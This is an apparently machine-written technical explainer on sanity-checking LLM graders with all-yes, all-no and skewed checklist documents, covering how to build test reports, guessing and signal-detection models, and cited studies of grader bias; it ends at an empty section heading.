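# All-yes, all-no and skewed answer patterns as sanity checks for LLM graders

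## Graders, checklists and the three answer patterns

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge or autorater, is a large language model (LLM) that judges a piece of evidence by answering questions about it or giving it a score. One simple way to test a grader is to give it three documents whose correct answers are already known: one where every answer is yes, one where every answer is no, and one with far more of one answer than the other. A grader that cannot tell the all-yes document from the all-no document has a serious fault, which a tester can find with very little material. Passing the test gives much weaker grounds for trusting the grader on ordinary cases, and hardly any for trusting a probability it states.

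People use LLM graders mainly because of cost. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model produces ratings quickly and cheaply. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, describe a language model with a written rubric as the default grader for open-ended work such as reports, summaries and medical answers. Developers also use the graders' verdicts as rewards when training new models, so a grader's faults can spread to those models.

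The rubric is often a checklist of yes/no questions, and the grader's answer to each one is called a verdict. The score may be the share of yes verdicts, as in CheckEval, which *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) describes. Checklists can make graders agree more with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the rank correlation between LLM graders rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed list of five to eight criteria per question replaced free scoring on a few abstract dimensions. Graders that agree with one another may still disagree with human experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

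### Verdicts that owe little to the evidence

A grader can give verdicts in the right format, with plausible reasons, even when the evidence had little to do with them. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear case. Software converted recorded runs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) into text, and LLM graders decided whether steps in those runs were mistakes. A fault in the conversion dropped every tool call, which left 53 of the 60 judged steps blank. The graders could answer "cannot decide". When the text stopped at the judged step, a configuration running Claude Opus 5 gave that answer at least once for every blank step. The other four configurations sometimes abstained, but they also marked many blank steps as errors. One of them, running GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps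 that the benchmark labels as errors and 22 of the 27 that it labels as correct. The graders still had the task and the earlier messages, but not the action they were judging, and nothing in their verdicts identified the missing calls.

Correct verdicts don't prove that a grader read the evidence, either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave language models 300 claims to check after removing the relevant evidence, so that only passages written for other claims remained. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a decision on 43 claims, and 27 of those decisions matched the dataset's label. A judge with 27 billion parameters decided 21, of which 17 matched. Some of the remaining passages may have been relevant to the claims, but others were not. A procedure in the same study that used several model calls rejected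 the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

Asking a grader for its reasons does not reliably reveal what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes graders whose verdicts shifted when researchers attached irrelevant labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, but who never mentioned the labels in their written justifications.

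### A checklist of 20 items

A checklist for a company's incident report, the account it writes after an outage, a data leak or some other failure, might have 20 yes/no items. Does the report include the time the incident began? Does it identify a root cause? Does it give the number of affected customers? Does it give a deadline for the repair? Here the tester writes the report, and so determines the correct verdict on each item. These 20 verdicts are the answer key.

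| Test document | Yes in the key | No in the key | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 20 | 0 | uniform document |
| All no | 0 | 20 | uniform document |
| Mostly yes | 15 | 5 | skewed document |
| Mostly no | 5 | 15 | mirrored document |

The mirrored document reverses every answer in the skewed document's key. If the skewed report includes the start time and omits the repair deadline, its mirror omits the start time and includes the deadline. The all-no report can be long and well written. For example, it could describe the company's regret and its long record of good service for several pages without containing any of the 20 facts.

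A pattern such as 15 yes and 5 no can be in the answer key or in a filled-in list given to the grader. In the first case, the grader receives the report and the 20 questions and has to work out which answers are yes. When the list is already filled in, the grader only has to turn the answers into a score or a probability.

A model might be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. It could find all 15 yeses and then attach a silly probability to them. Asgari and colleagues showed how much the scoring step can matter by keeping a grader's item verdicts fixed and changing only the rule for combining them, which was plain arithmetic with no model involved. Only 5.6% of the correct reports passed when the rule required a yes on every check, but 69.4% passed when it allowed a single no.

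The two tasks also differ in what makes an answer right. The text of the report determines the right verdict on the start time, but a list with 15 yeses doesn't determine the right probability unless someone supplies a scoring rule or knows how often the hypothesis is true for such lists.

### What it means to read the evidence

For these tests, a grader reads the evidence if its verdict changes when the relevant evidence changes and otherwise stays the same. This causal criterion follows the definition of validity by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, which *Position* (2025) sets out. Under that definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcome.

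Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the definition into two rates. Write J(x) for the verdict on a text x, and Tx for the same text after an edit T. Then:

- invariance S = Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)], over edits that leave the correct verdict as it was;
- sensitivity R = Pr[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], over edits that change the correct verdict.

A judge that always gives the same answer has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer stuck on one reading. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A judge that ignores the content can therefore get a perfect score on either rate alone.

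Seven judges in their experiment decided whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. At comparable settings, the judges reached an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319, so their verdicts changed on fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed them. The edits were small, such as a deleted hedge or a wider population, and human annotators determined which ones changed the correct verdict. A deleted "may" is easier to overlook than a report's missing start time, so there is no reason to expect the same sensitivity on a checklist of plain facts.

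Suppose the tester deletes the start time from the all-yes version of the incident report. The verdict on that item should change to no, and the other 19 should stay the same. If the tester changes the layout instead, all 20 should stay the same. Swapping the all-yes report for the all-no report makes 20 relevant changes at once, which makes the test efficient. But if a verdict differs between the two reports, something in the text caused the difference, and not necessarily the sentence that bears on that item.

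More closely matched cases can narrow down the cause. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges that were meant to flag answers citing a document that a newer one had replaced. They paired each faulty answer with a correct version by keeping the answer the same and moving the date in the question to before the replacement existed. In their pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have looked like a careful checker if they had measured only its catch rate.

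### Ways to answer arbitrarily

The crudest failure is to give the same answer to every item, such as yes to all 20, whatever the report contains. Answering yes throughout scores 20 out of 20 on the all-yes document, 15 on the skewed document and 0 on the all-no document. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to prompt wording, put the correct candidate first in every comparison. Most judges scored a perfect 1.000, which reflected the layout rather than their judgement. When the set includes both orders, a judge that always picks the first candidate scores 0.500.

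High accuracy can also hide a grader's habit of answering no. One model-written checklist that Asgari and colleagues studied passed only 5.6% of correct reports and failed 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set where nine in ten reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set. The checklist failed so many correct reports because it required things the task hadn't asked for, but a grader that always answered no would get about the same accuracy on the unbalanced set.

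A grader that flipped a fair coin would give about ten yeses on each of the four documents. Real graders also change their answers when someone repeats the same request, but much less often. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the pairs deliberately chosen to be similar in quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. On the worst pair 56% did, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 items ten times each at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. The mean flip rate was 6.4%, and all the flips came from 20% of the items. An item about whether a report contains a date ought to be easy to judge consistently. But consistent answers don't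 show that a grader has read the document, since a grader that always says yes is consistent too.

A habitual lean is milder than a constant answer. The grader follows the evidence on some items and tends to answer yes, or tends to answer no, on the rest. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy stayed high and hid the lean. Educational researchers use a related term, severity, for a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that the severity of 12 models grading the same Portuguese essays spanned 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their correlations with human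 scores fell in a narrow band. A grader with a strong lean may therefore rank essays about as well as other graders do, so a test has to measure the lean separately from how well the grader reads. The all-yes and all-no documents, combined with a simple guessing model, make this possible.

The hardest habit to spot is grading by overall impression. An impression grader judges how favourable a document is as a whole and answers yes to that share of the items, regardless of what each item asks about. It gets both uniform documents right. On the skewed document it correctly answers yes 15 times, but the wrong items are as likely to get a yes as the right ones. This grader is an idealised case of what educational researchers call halo, in which a rater's general impression of an essay influences the sub-scores for grammar, argument and so on. Sunkavalli found halo in LLM graders too, and halved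 it by asking for each sub-score in a separate call. The study found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human raters do.

### Where the test comes from

No single paper appears to have introduced this test for LLM graders, which draws on several lines of work. Survey researchers have long worried about acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement, and they include statements with the opposite meaning to detect it. Laboratory scientists run a positive control, a sample that should produce a signal, and a negative control, which should not. An assay that gives a signal for both is useless, as is a grader that answers yes to every question on both the all-yes and all-no documents.

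Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, applied laboratory controls to judges that compare two answers. The negative control was a pair of identical answers, which should end in a tie, and the positive control was a pair with a known better answer. Two Qwen configurations never preferred one of the identical answers in 102 trials, under either of two sets of instructions. They also picked the better answer often enough to pass the positive control with neutral instructions, but both fell below the threshold with strict instructions, and one picked the better answer only 59% of the time. A judge can evidently pass the negative control because it is reluctant to choose either answer.

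The work most similar to the uniform documents is *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), by Dev, Sloan and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND. They used language models to rewrite records of AI agents at work so that some satisfied a rubric and others violated it. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 15 of 16 satisfying records and 11 of 16 violating ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro erred in the other direction, with 12 of the satisfying records and 14 of the violating ones correct. Sixteen records of each kind are too few to rank the two models firmly, but a single accuracy figure would have hidden their opposite errors.

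Other studies also use uniform answer keys. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can detect concepts that researchers have injected into them, includes 16 control questions whose answer is always no and eight whose answer is always yes. A related check uses hand-made cases with known scores. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers took one excellent written solution to a chemistry problem, spoiled it by hand in various ways, and checked whether an LLM grader gave each version the expected score. It eventually did, but they had revised the grader's instructions on those same cases, so the match is weaker evidence than a pass on fresh ones would have been.

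## Building the test documents

A tester can build every document for the 20-item checklist from short passages, with a yes version and a no version for each item. The yes version contains the fact that the item asks about, and the no version omits it. Twenty yes versions make the all-yes report, 20 no versions make the all-no report, and a mixture makes a skewed one. The tester can then trace a wrong verdict to a sentence or two.

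### Writing the passages

The versions of a passage should differ in the fact and in as little else as possible. The table gives passages for three of the 20 items. It has two kinds of "no" version, because a report can state that a fact is missing or leave the subject out.

| Item | Yes | No, by denial | No, by silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report include the time the incident began? | The payment service stopped responding at 02:14 on 3 March, and the engineer on call restarted it from our Leeds office. | The payment service stopped responding at an hour we cannot establish, and the engineer on call restarted it from our Leeds office. | The payment service stopped responding to requests from customers' phones, and the engineer on call restarted it from our Leeds office. |
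| Does it give the number of affected customers? | The outage affected 4,180 of our customers, and the support team has posted an apology on our website. | The outage affected an unknown number of customers, and the support team has posted an apology on our website. | The outage affected some of our business customers, and the support team has posted an apology on our website. |
| Does it give a deadline for the repair? | Engineers will complete the permanent repair by 30 June, and the operations director will report on it to the board. | Engineers have set no deadline for the permanent repair, and the operations director will report on it to the board. | Engineers will complete the permanent repair with outside help, and the operations director will report on it to the board. |

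The versions of each passage differ in length by at most one word. If the yes versions were longer, a grader could tell the all-yes report from the all-no report by length alone. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, which tests whether irrelevant labels sway LLM judges. In one of their two datasets, they paired answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 20%.

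The yes and no versions also need to match in tone. If a no version says "we honestly have no idea how many people this hit", a grader could recognise the all-no report by its tone. Even when the tone matches, a grader could still recognise the all-no report by its poor overall quality, since it lacks 20 facts. The skewed documents are included partly for that reason.

A passage can also affect the answer to a different item. If the repair passage mentioned "the faulty storage controller", the all-no report would come close to identifying a root cause, and the key's "no" for that item would be doubtful. The tester therefore has to compare all 60 passages (20 passages in three versions each) with all 20 items, which takes 1,200 quick checks.

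You can also make a no version by damaging a good text, as researchers at Google DeepMind did with a solution to a chemistry problem in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Their grader gave separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). To lower legibility, they replaced explanations with flowery language, then nonsense, and finally random characters. To lower coverage, they cut larger and larger parts of the derivation until only a statement of intent to solve the problem remained.

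They also damaged many other solutions automatically, for example by encoding the letters, translating the text into an invented language or deleting paragraphs. They couldn't set the correct scores for these in advance, so they only checked that the relevant score fell, and that it fell sharply when the damage was severe. Legibility dropped to between 0 and 50% of the maximum for the scrambled texts. Texts with missing steps scored lower on coverage but often still scored high on legibility, as they should have. A checklist of plain facts is easier to work with, because removing the start time changes one verdict from yes to no and nobody has to estimate a score.

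Dev and colleagues automated more of the work in their harness. A language model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict flips but the topic and overall structure stay the same. Other rewrites should leave the verdict unchanged. For these, the model paraphrases the text, changes its length but not its facts, or adds blank lines, extra spaces and indentation. For rubrics with several score levels, the model writes a text for each level and a second model checks the result. If the text misses its level, the harness tries again at a higher temperature. Records of AI agents need more steps, since an edit to one message can contradict a later one. One model plans the edits, another makes them in order, and a third keeps a running summary so that each edit fits the earlier ones.

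### Silence and denial

Each item in the incident checklist is about what the report includes, so the right answer is no both when the report contains a denial, such as "Nobody knows when the incident started", and when it omits the subject. But denials and omissions can expose different faults in a grader. A grader that matches keywords may answer yes to "Engineers have set no deadline for the permanent repair", because the sentence contains the item's own words. A grader that assumes a report includes whatever such reports usually contain is more likely to get omissions wrong. The tester should therefore make two all-no reports, one with denials and one with omissions, and record their scores separately.

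Silence is harder to interpret when an item is about the event itself. If the question is "Did the company notify the regulator?", a report stating that it didn't makes the answer no, but a report that never mentions the regulator leaves the question open. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), silence is enough for a no only when the evidence is complete over its scope and that scope covers the whole question. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles in the evidence does. The answer is no if the evidence is the official index of the whole conference, but can't be determined from the top 20 search results or a complete index of the main track only.

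Min and colleagues generated 2,500 pairs of test cases in which the question and the listed facts were the same and only the coverage of the source differed. Models from three families often answered no when the source was too narrow or too incomplete to justify that answer, especially when the text only implied that the source was incomplete. Changing the prompt tended to replace these errors with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the source was complete.

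The same design works for an incident report. The tester can write "This section lists every authority we notified" above a list that omits the regulator, which makes the answer to "Was the regulator notified?" no. Changing "every authority" to "some of the authorities" makes the answer unknown, so the grader needs "cannot tell" as a third option. If the grader can only answer yes or no, the tester should leave such items out of the silent report.

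A grader's instructions can also determine how it treats missing information. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, uses a fact-checking prompt with three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. The prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. Without that rule, according to the paper, a naive judge confuses evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that refutes it. The rule makes sense for fact-checking but would be wrong for the incident checklist, where a missing start time means the answer is no. So a grader can get the silent report wrong because of its instructions, even if it reads the report correctly.

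In real records, how often an item is recorded as absent, rather than not mentioned, varies from item to item. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* uses Dutch general practitioners' notes on 2,000 patients with lower respiratory tract infections. The doctors recorded fever as present in 25.1% of patients and as absent in 33.2%. They recorded cough as absent in only 1.4% and did not mention it in 23.2%.

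### Checking the key with people

Before any grader sees the documents, at least two people who don't know the key should answer all 20 items for each one. If a reader's answer differs from the key, the tester rewrites the passage or the item. People often disagree about checklist items, even in their own field. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, answered 4,052 yes/no items about AI-written financial reports. They were unanimous on 3,112 and split on the other 23%. Items about plain facts should produce much less disagreement, so if two careful readers can't agree on whether a report gives a repair deadline, the passage is at fault.

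People need to check both the yes and the no versions, particularly if a model wrote them. In Dev and colleagues' harness, human reviewers can accept, edit or reject each generated text. For three of the four benchmarks, they accepted the texts without changes. For the fourth, which consisted of records of AI agents responding to harmful requests, they had to edit 14 of the 16 records that should have violated the rubric, but only 2 of the 16 that should have satisfied it. The main cause was the safety guardrails in GPT-4o, which had rewritten the records. An incident report is unlikely to trigger those guardrails, but one version could still be worse than the other for different reasons.

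### Arranging the answers

There are 15,504 ways to choose which five of the 20 items get a no, and a single choice can happen to match the grader's guesses. If the five noes fall on facts that companies usually leave out, a grader could do well on the skewed document without reading it, just by answering as if it were a typical incident report.

Four skewed documents can prevent this. The tester divides the 20 items into four groups of five and uses the no versions of a different group in each document. Each skewed document also has its mirror. Together with the all-yes report and the silent all-no report, that makes ten documents and 200 verdicts. Every item now has the right answer yes in five documents and no in the other five. A grader that gives the same list of 20 answers whatever the document gets exactly 100 of the 200 right, however well it chose the list. (The all-no report made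 from denials would upset this balance, which is another reason to score it separately.)

Real reports seldom provide such a balance. Luan and colleagues had language models write 14,450 items based on existing reports and kept the 3,687 on which three LLM judges agreed for every report. Of these, 1,056 got a yes for all ten reports on their topic and 31 got a no for all ten. Luan and colleagues dropped both kinds because they can't separate good reports from bad ones. A tester who writes the documents can keep the always-yes items, since the versions written to get a no supply the cases that the real reports lacked.

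The score a grader could get without reading the documents is worth calculating for any test set. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this for two existing datasets. On a dataset of ratings of AI assistants' replies, constant predictions that ignored the replies matched the human ratings 60.0% of the time, while three low-cost LLM judges that read the replies matched them between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. On the other dataset, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer scored 68.1%, and none of the judges' scores differed significantly from that.

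The tester should also shuffle the passages in the report and, separately, the questions on the checklist. If both lists have the same order and the 15 yeses come first, a grader that starts with yes and keeps repeating it gets most of the answers right. For shuffling to work, each passage has to make sense on its own, without phrases like "as noted above". The order of the answer options can matter too. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models that grade with a rubric tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the list, and a few random orders are enough to reduce the resulting error for most models. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options for each verdict of their LLM judges and logged the random seed so they could recreate the order.

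Finally, the set needs a document on an unrelated subject, such as a museum guide of about the same length. Every question about whether it includes the facts of an incident should be answered no. If a grader answers yes to many items on the all-no report but to none on the museum guide, words about outages and repairs are probably triggering the yeses. If it answers yes to many items on both, it probably tends to answer yes regardless of the document.

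### Running the grader

A tester can send the grader one item per call, with the whole report each time, or all 20 items in a single call. The ten documents take 200 calls the first way and ten the second. The choice can change the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had language models grade 2,000 short texts in random batches of 25, then regrouped the texts at random and ran the models again. For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the new batches changed 11–22% of decisions about whether comments were harmful or students' answers were correct. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. One model graded a student's answer as correct, with a probability of 0.97, when the answer was graded alone, but as partly correct in two of three batches.

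Part of the effect came from the model's own earlier verdicts. When Xie and Alanwar replaced these with verdicts from another batch and kept the texts the same, 7–23% of decisions changed. On an easy task, judging whether reviews were favourable, only 2.9–3.9% changed. The rates may differ here because their items were separate texts, while these 20 questions concern one report. Still, earlier verdicts could distort the results for uniform documents in particular. After 11 yeses in a row, a model may be more likely to answer yes again, which is also the correct answer on the all-yes report. Asking one question per call rules this out. Providers can store the processed report and reuse it from call to call, which Xie and Alanwar expect to recover most of the extra cost.

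Rao and Callison-Burch graded each rubric item in a separate call for their main results, to avoid halo effects, and then repeated the experiment with the whole rubric in one call. Their main conclusions held, although individual figures changed. It makes sense to test the grader in the mode it will use in practice, then run the other mode once for comparison.

Testers also need to repeat each call, because one run can't show whether an error is a consistent misreading or a one-off mistake. Luan and colleagues put around 100 items in one prompt and ran the same prompts three times. Of 6,625 verdicts, 9.01% changed at least once, which would be about two on a 20-item checklist. The rate was highest, at 10.04%, for items about a report's insight, and lowest, at 6.85%, for items about whether it followed instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 was far more consistent in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark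 for coding agents, where it graded 510 items five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of them. The studies used different material, so the gap is hard to explain, although the narrow, self-contained items in *SWE Atlas* may have helped. If a grader misses the repair deadline in all five of five runs, the tester should reread the passage before blaming the grader. However, repeats don't enlarge the sample of items.

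### Hiding the answer key

A file name such as "all_no_03.txt" reveals the answer to the grader, and a heading like "weak example" or an earlier document in the same conversation might do the same. The tester should give the files random names, store the key elsewhere and start a new conversation for every call.

Labels can change verdicts even when they contain much less information than that. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries. The summaries in a pair were usually about equally good. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The models judged the pairs without labels, with labels identifying whether a language model or older software had written each summary, with those labels swapped, and with uninformative placebo labels. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each model chose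 the first summary when prompted for a direct verdict.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels the choices were split almost evenly, and with true labels three of the five models chose the first summary every time. If the models were following the labels, swapping them should have moved the choices towards the second summary, but the models still chose the first at least 750 times. The paper describes this result inconsistently, as negligible movement towards the misleading label in one place and as strong anchoring in another. The counts show that adding labels changed many verdicts, but it's less clear that the models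 were following the labels.

Marioriyad and colleagues provide better evidence that a label's content matters. They attached invented labels to two answers, then swapped the labels and compared how often a judge chose the first answer in each case. GPT-4o chose it 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other answer 1950 than when the dates were reversed. For Claude 3 Haiku, judging creative writing, the difference was 71 points. Labels for the writer's gender shifted the choices by 6 points at most. A file name that reveals the answer key is much more relevant to the answer than a date, so it would probably have at least as strong an effect.

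Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect of labels by making the models quote evidence for each criterion first, and then score the summaries using only those notes. With this prompt, the models called 824 to 937 of the 1,000 unlabelled pairs ties, and 825 to 925 of the pairs with true labels. When the prompt only told the models to consider the criteria, without first collecting quotations, they chose the first summary between 97 and 206 times without labels and between 660 and 920 times with true ones. A checklist grader could also quote the relevant sentence before each verdict, but the test should only include this step if the grader will use it in practice. If the grader will normally see file names or source labels, the tester can add harmless ones in a separate run and count how many verdicts change.

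## All-yes and all-no documents: how much is reading and how much is guessing

The all-yes and all-no reports only work as a test when used together, because a grader that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on one and zero on the other.

H is the share of yes verdicts on the all-yes document, and F is the share of yes verdicts on the all-no document. A perfect grader has H = 1 and F = 0. A grader that always answers yes has H = 1 and F = 1, and one that flips a coin has about 0.5 for both. If a grader is equally likely to answer yes on either document, H and F differ only by chance. A clear gap between them therefore means that something in the documents affected the verdicts, although it could be the overall impression they give rather than the facts.

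Published results show that testing a grader on only positive or only negative cases can be misleading. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), eight of the 14 model configurations that checked citations got at least 99% of the easy positive cases right, so they would look about equally good on those cases alone. But their false-positive rates ranged from 11.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 52.0% for GPT-4o mini. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs that language models write, has an example of the opposite problem. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

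### The guessing model

Suppose the grader reads some items and guesses the rest. The reading rate, r, is the share of items on which the verdict follows the evidence. The yes-guessing rate, g, is the share of unread items that the grader answers yes. An item whose right answer is yes gets a yes if the grader reads it, or if the grader doesn't read it and guesses yes. An item whose right answer is no gets a yes only from a guess. So:

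- H = r + (1 − r)g
- F = (1 − r)g

Subtracting F from H leaves r = H − F, and dividing F by the unread share gives g = F/(1 − r).

A grader that answers yes to 19 of the 20 items on the all-yes report and to 7 of the 20 on the all-no report has H = 0.95 and F = 0.35. Then r = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and g = 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. On each report, the grader reads 12 items and guesses on the other 8, answering yes to 7 of those 8. The all-yes report therefore gets 12 + 7 = 19 yeses, and the all-no report gets only the 7 guessed yeses.

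H alone isn't enough to make this estimate, because a grader with H = 0.95 might read 95% of the items and guess no on the rest, or read nothing and answer yes 95% of the time.

Under this model, accuracy on an equal number of yes and no items depends only on r and equals (1 + r)/2, or 80% in the example. This is also the "balanced accuracy", the average of the accuracy on yes items and the accuracy on no items, so doubling a published balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the reading rate. A much stricter grader with r = 0.60 and g = 0.125 would have H = 0.65 and F = 0.05, which gives the same balanced accuracy, but it would make most of its mistakes on the all-yes report. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pair like this, although the task was deciding when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65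 and 0.64, which correspond to reading rates of 0.30 and 0.28. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

If r is negative, the grader answered yes more often on the all-no report than on the all-yes report. Guessing cannot explain this, so the tester should look for a fault, such as software that swaps the two answers. If r is exactly 1, the grader read every item and g is undefined.

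The formulas also assume that the grader reads yes items and no items equally well, which may be false. Noticing a start time is probably easier than noticing that a report has none. Suppose the grader reads 90% of the items whose right answer is yes but only 30% of those whose right answer is no, and guesses yes on half of the rest. Then H = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95 and F = 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, the same as before. H and F alone can't determine the two reading rates and g, because that would take three measurements. H − F is still useful, since it is a weighted average of the two reading rates and so lies between them, but the formulas would put g at 0.875 when it is really 0.5. Comparing F on the all-no report that omits the facts with F on the one that denies them at least shows whether one kind of no is harder to read.

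### A threshold instead of guesses

The guessing model treats each item as either read or unread. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, the grader instead gets some amount of evidence for a yes from every item and answers yes when that amount exceeds a threshold. The amounts form two bell curves, one for items whose right answer is yes and one for items whose right answer is no, and the yes curve is centered on a higher amount. Because the curves overlap, the grader makes mistakes wherever it puts the threshold.

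The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas for two curves of equal width:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

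Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0. In the example, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.35) = −0.385, which makes d′ about 2.03 and c about −0.63. The negative c means the grader leans towards yes. On this account, the grader reads all 20 items and says yes on rather weak evidence.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the grader is guessing on 40% of the items, telling it to be stricter will turn some wrong yeses into right noes and an equal share of right yeses into wrong noes, so balanced accuracy will stay at 80%. If the threshold is too low, moving it to the midpoint will give H = 0.845 and F = 0.155, and balanced accuracy will rise to 84.5% even though the grader reads no better.

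### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts fit a single pair of H and F values perfectly, so the tester needs more pairs from the same grader. The tester can get them by varying how strict the instructions are, for example by adding "answer yes only if the report states the fact explicitly" or "answer yes if the report gives any indication of the fact". If the grader guesses, H and F should stay 0.60 apart as they change. If it uses a threshold, they should follow the curve for d′ = 2.03, which Gupta and Tanwisuth write as H = Φ[Φ⁻¹(F) + d′]. Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as z.

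| F under the new instructions | H if the grader guesses | H if it uses a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | impossible | 0.98 |

An instruction that lowered F to 0.05 wouldn't help distinguish the line from the curve, because they cross there. A moderately strict instruction would be more informative. So would an extremely lenient one, because a grader that reads 60% of the items can answer yes to at most the other 40% on the all-no report.

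The experiment requires an instruction that changes how strict the grader is without changing how well the grader reads. Models do respond to such instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of four safety judges' verdicts. As expected, at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured both d′ and c, but for refusals rather than grading. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities. Every model refused more readily when the prompt prioritised refusing (average c of 0.30) than when it prioritised answering (0.55). Sensitivity changed less consistently. Average d′ was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. These shifts are too small to decide between the two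 accounts. With d′ fixed at 2.35, raising c from 0.30 to 0.55 lowers H − F only from 0.74 to 0.69, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

Temperature is a poor substitute for instructions because changing it affects both sensitivity and criterion. Cacioli (2026) found this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which tested three models on 168,000 trials of factual discrimination.

Another experiment by Dong and colleagues gives some support to the sharp division. They asked models whether using a tool made sense in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to score how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3. If the models were comparing an amount of evidence with a threshold, yeses should have become steadily more common as the score rose. In the 21 models with the clearest criteria, the share of yeses jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side.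 No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. But the score measures how much a tool helps, not how plainly a report states a fact, so the pattern may not hold for a checklist.

Until someone has run the strictness experiment on a given grader, it seems safest to report H and F, and to present r and g as one possible interpretation of them.

### How many verdicts the estimate needs

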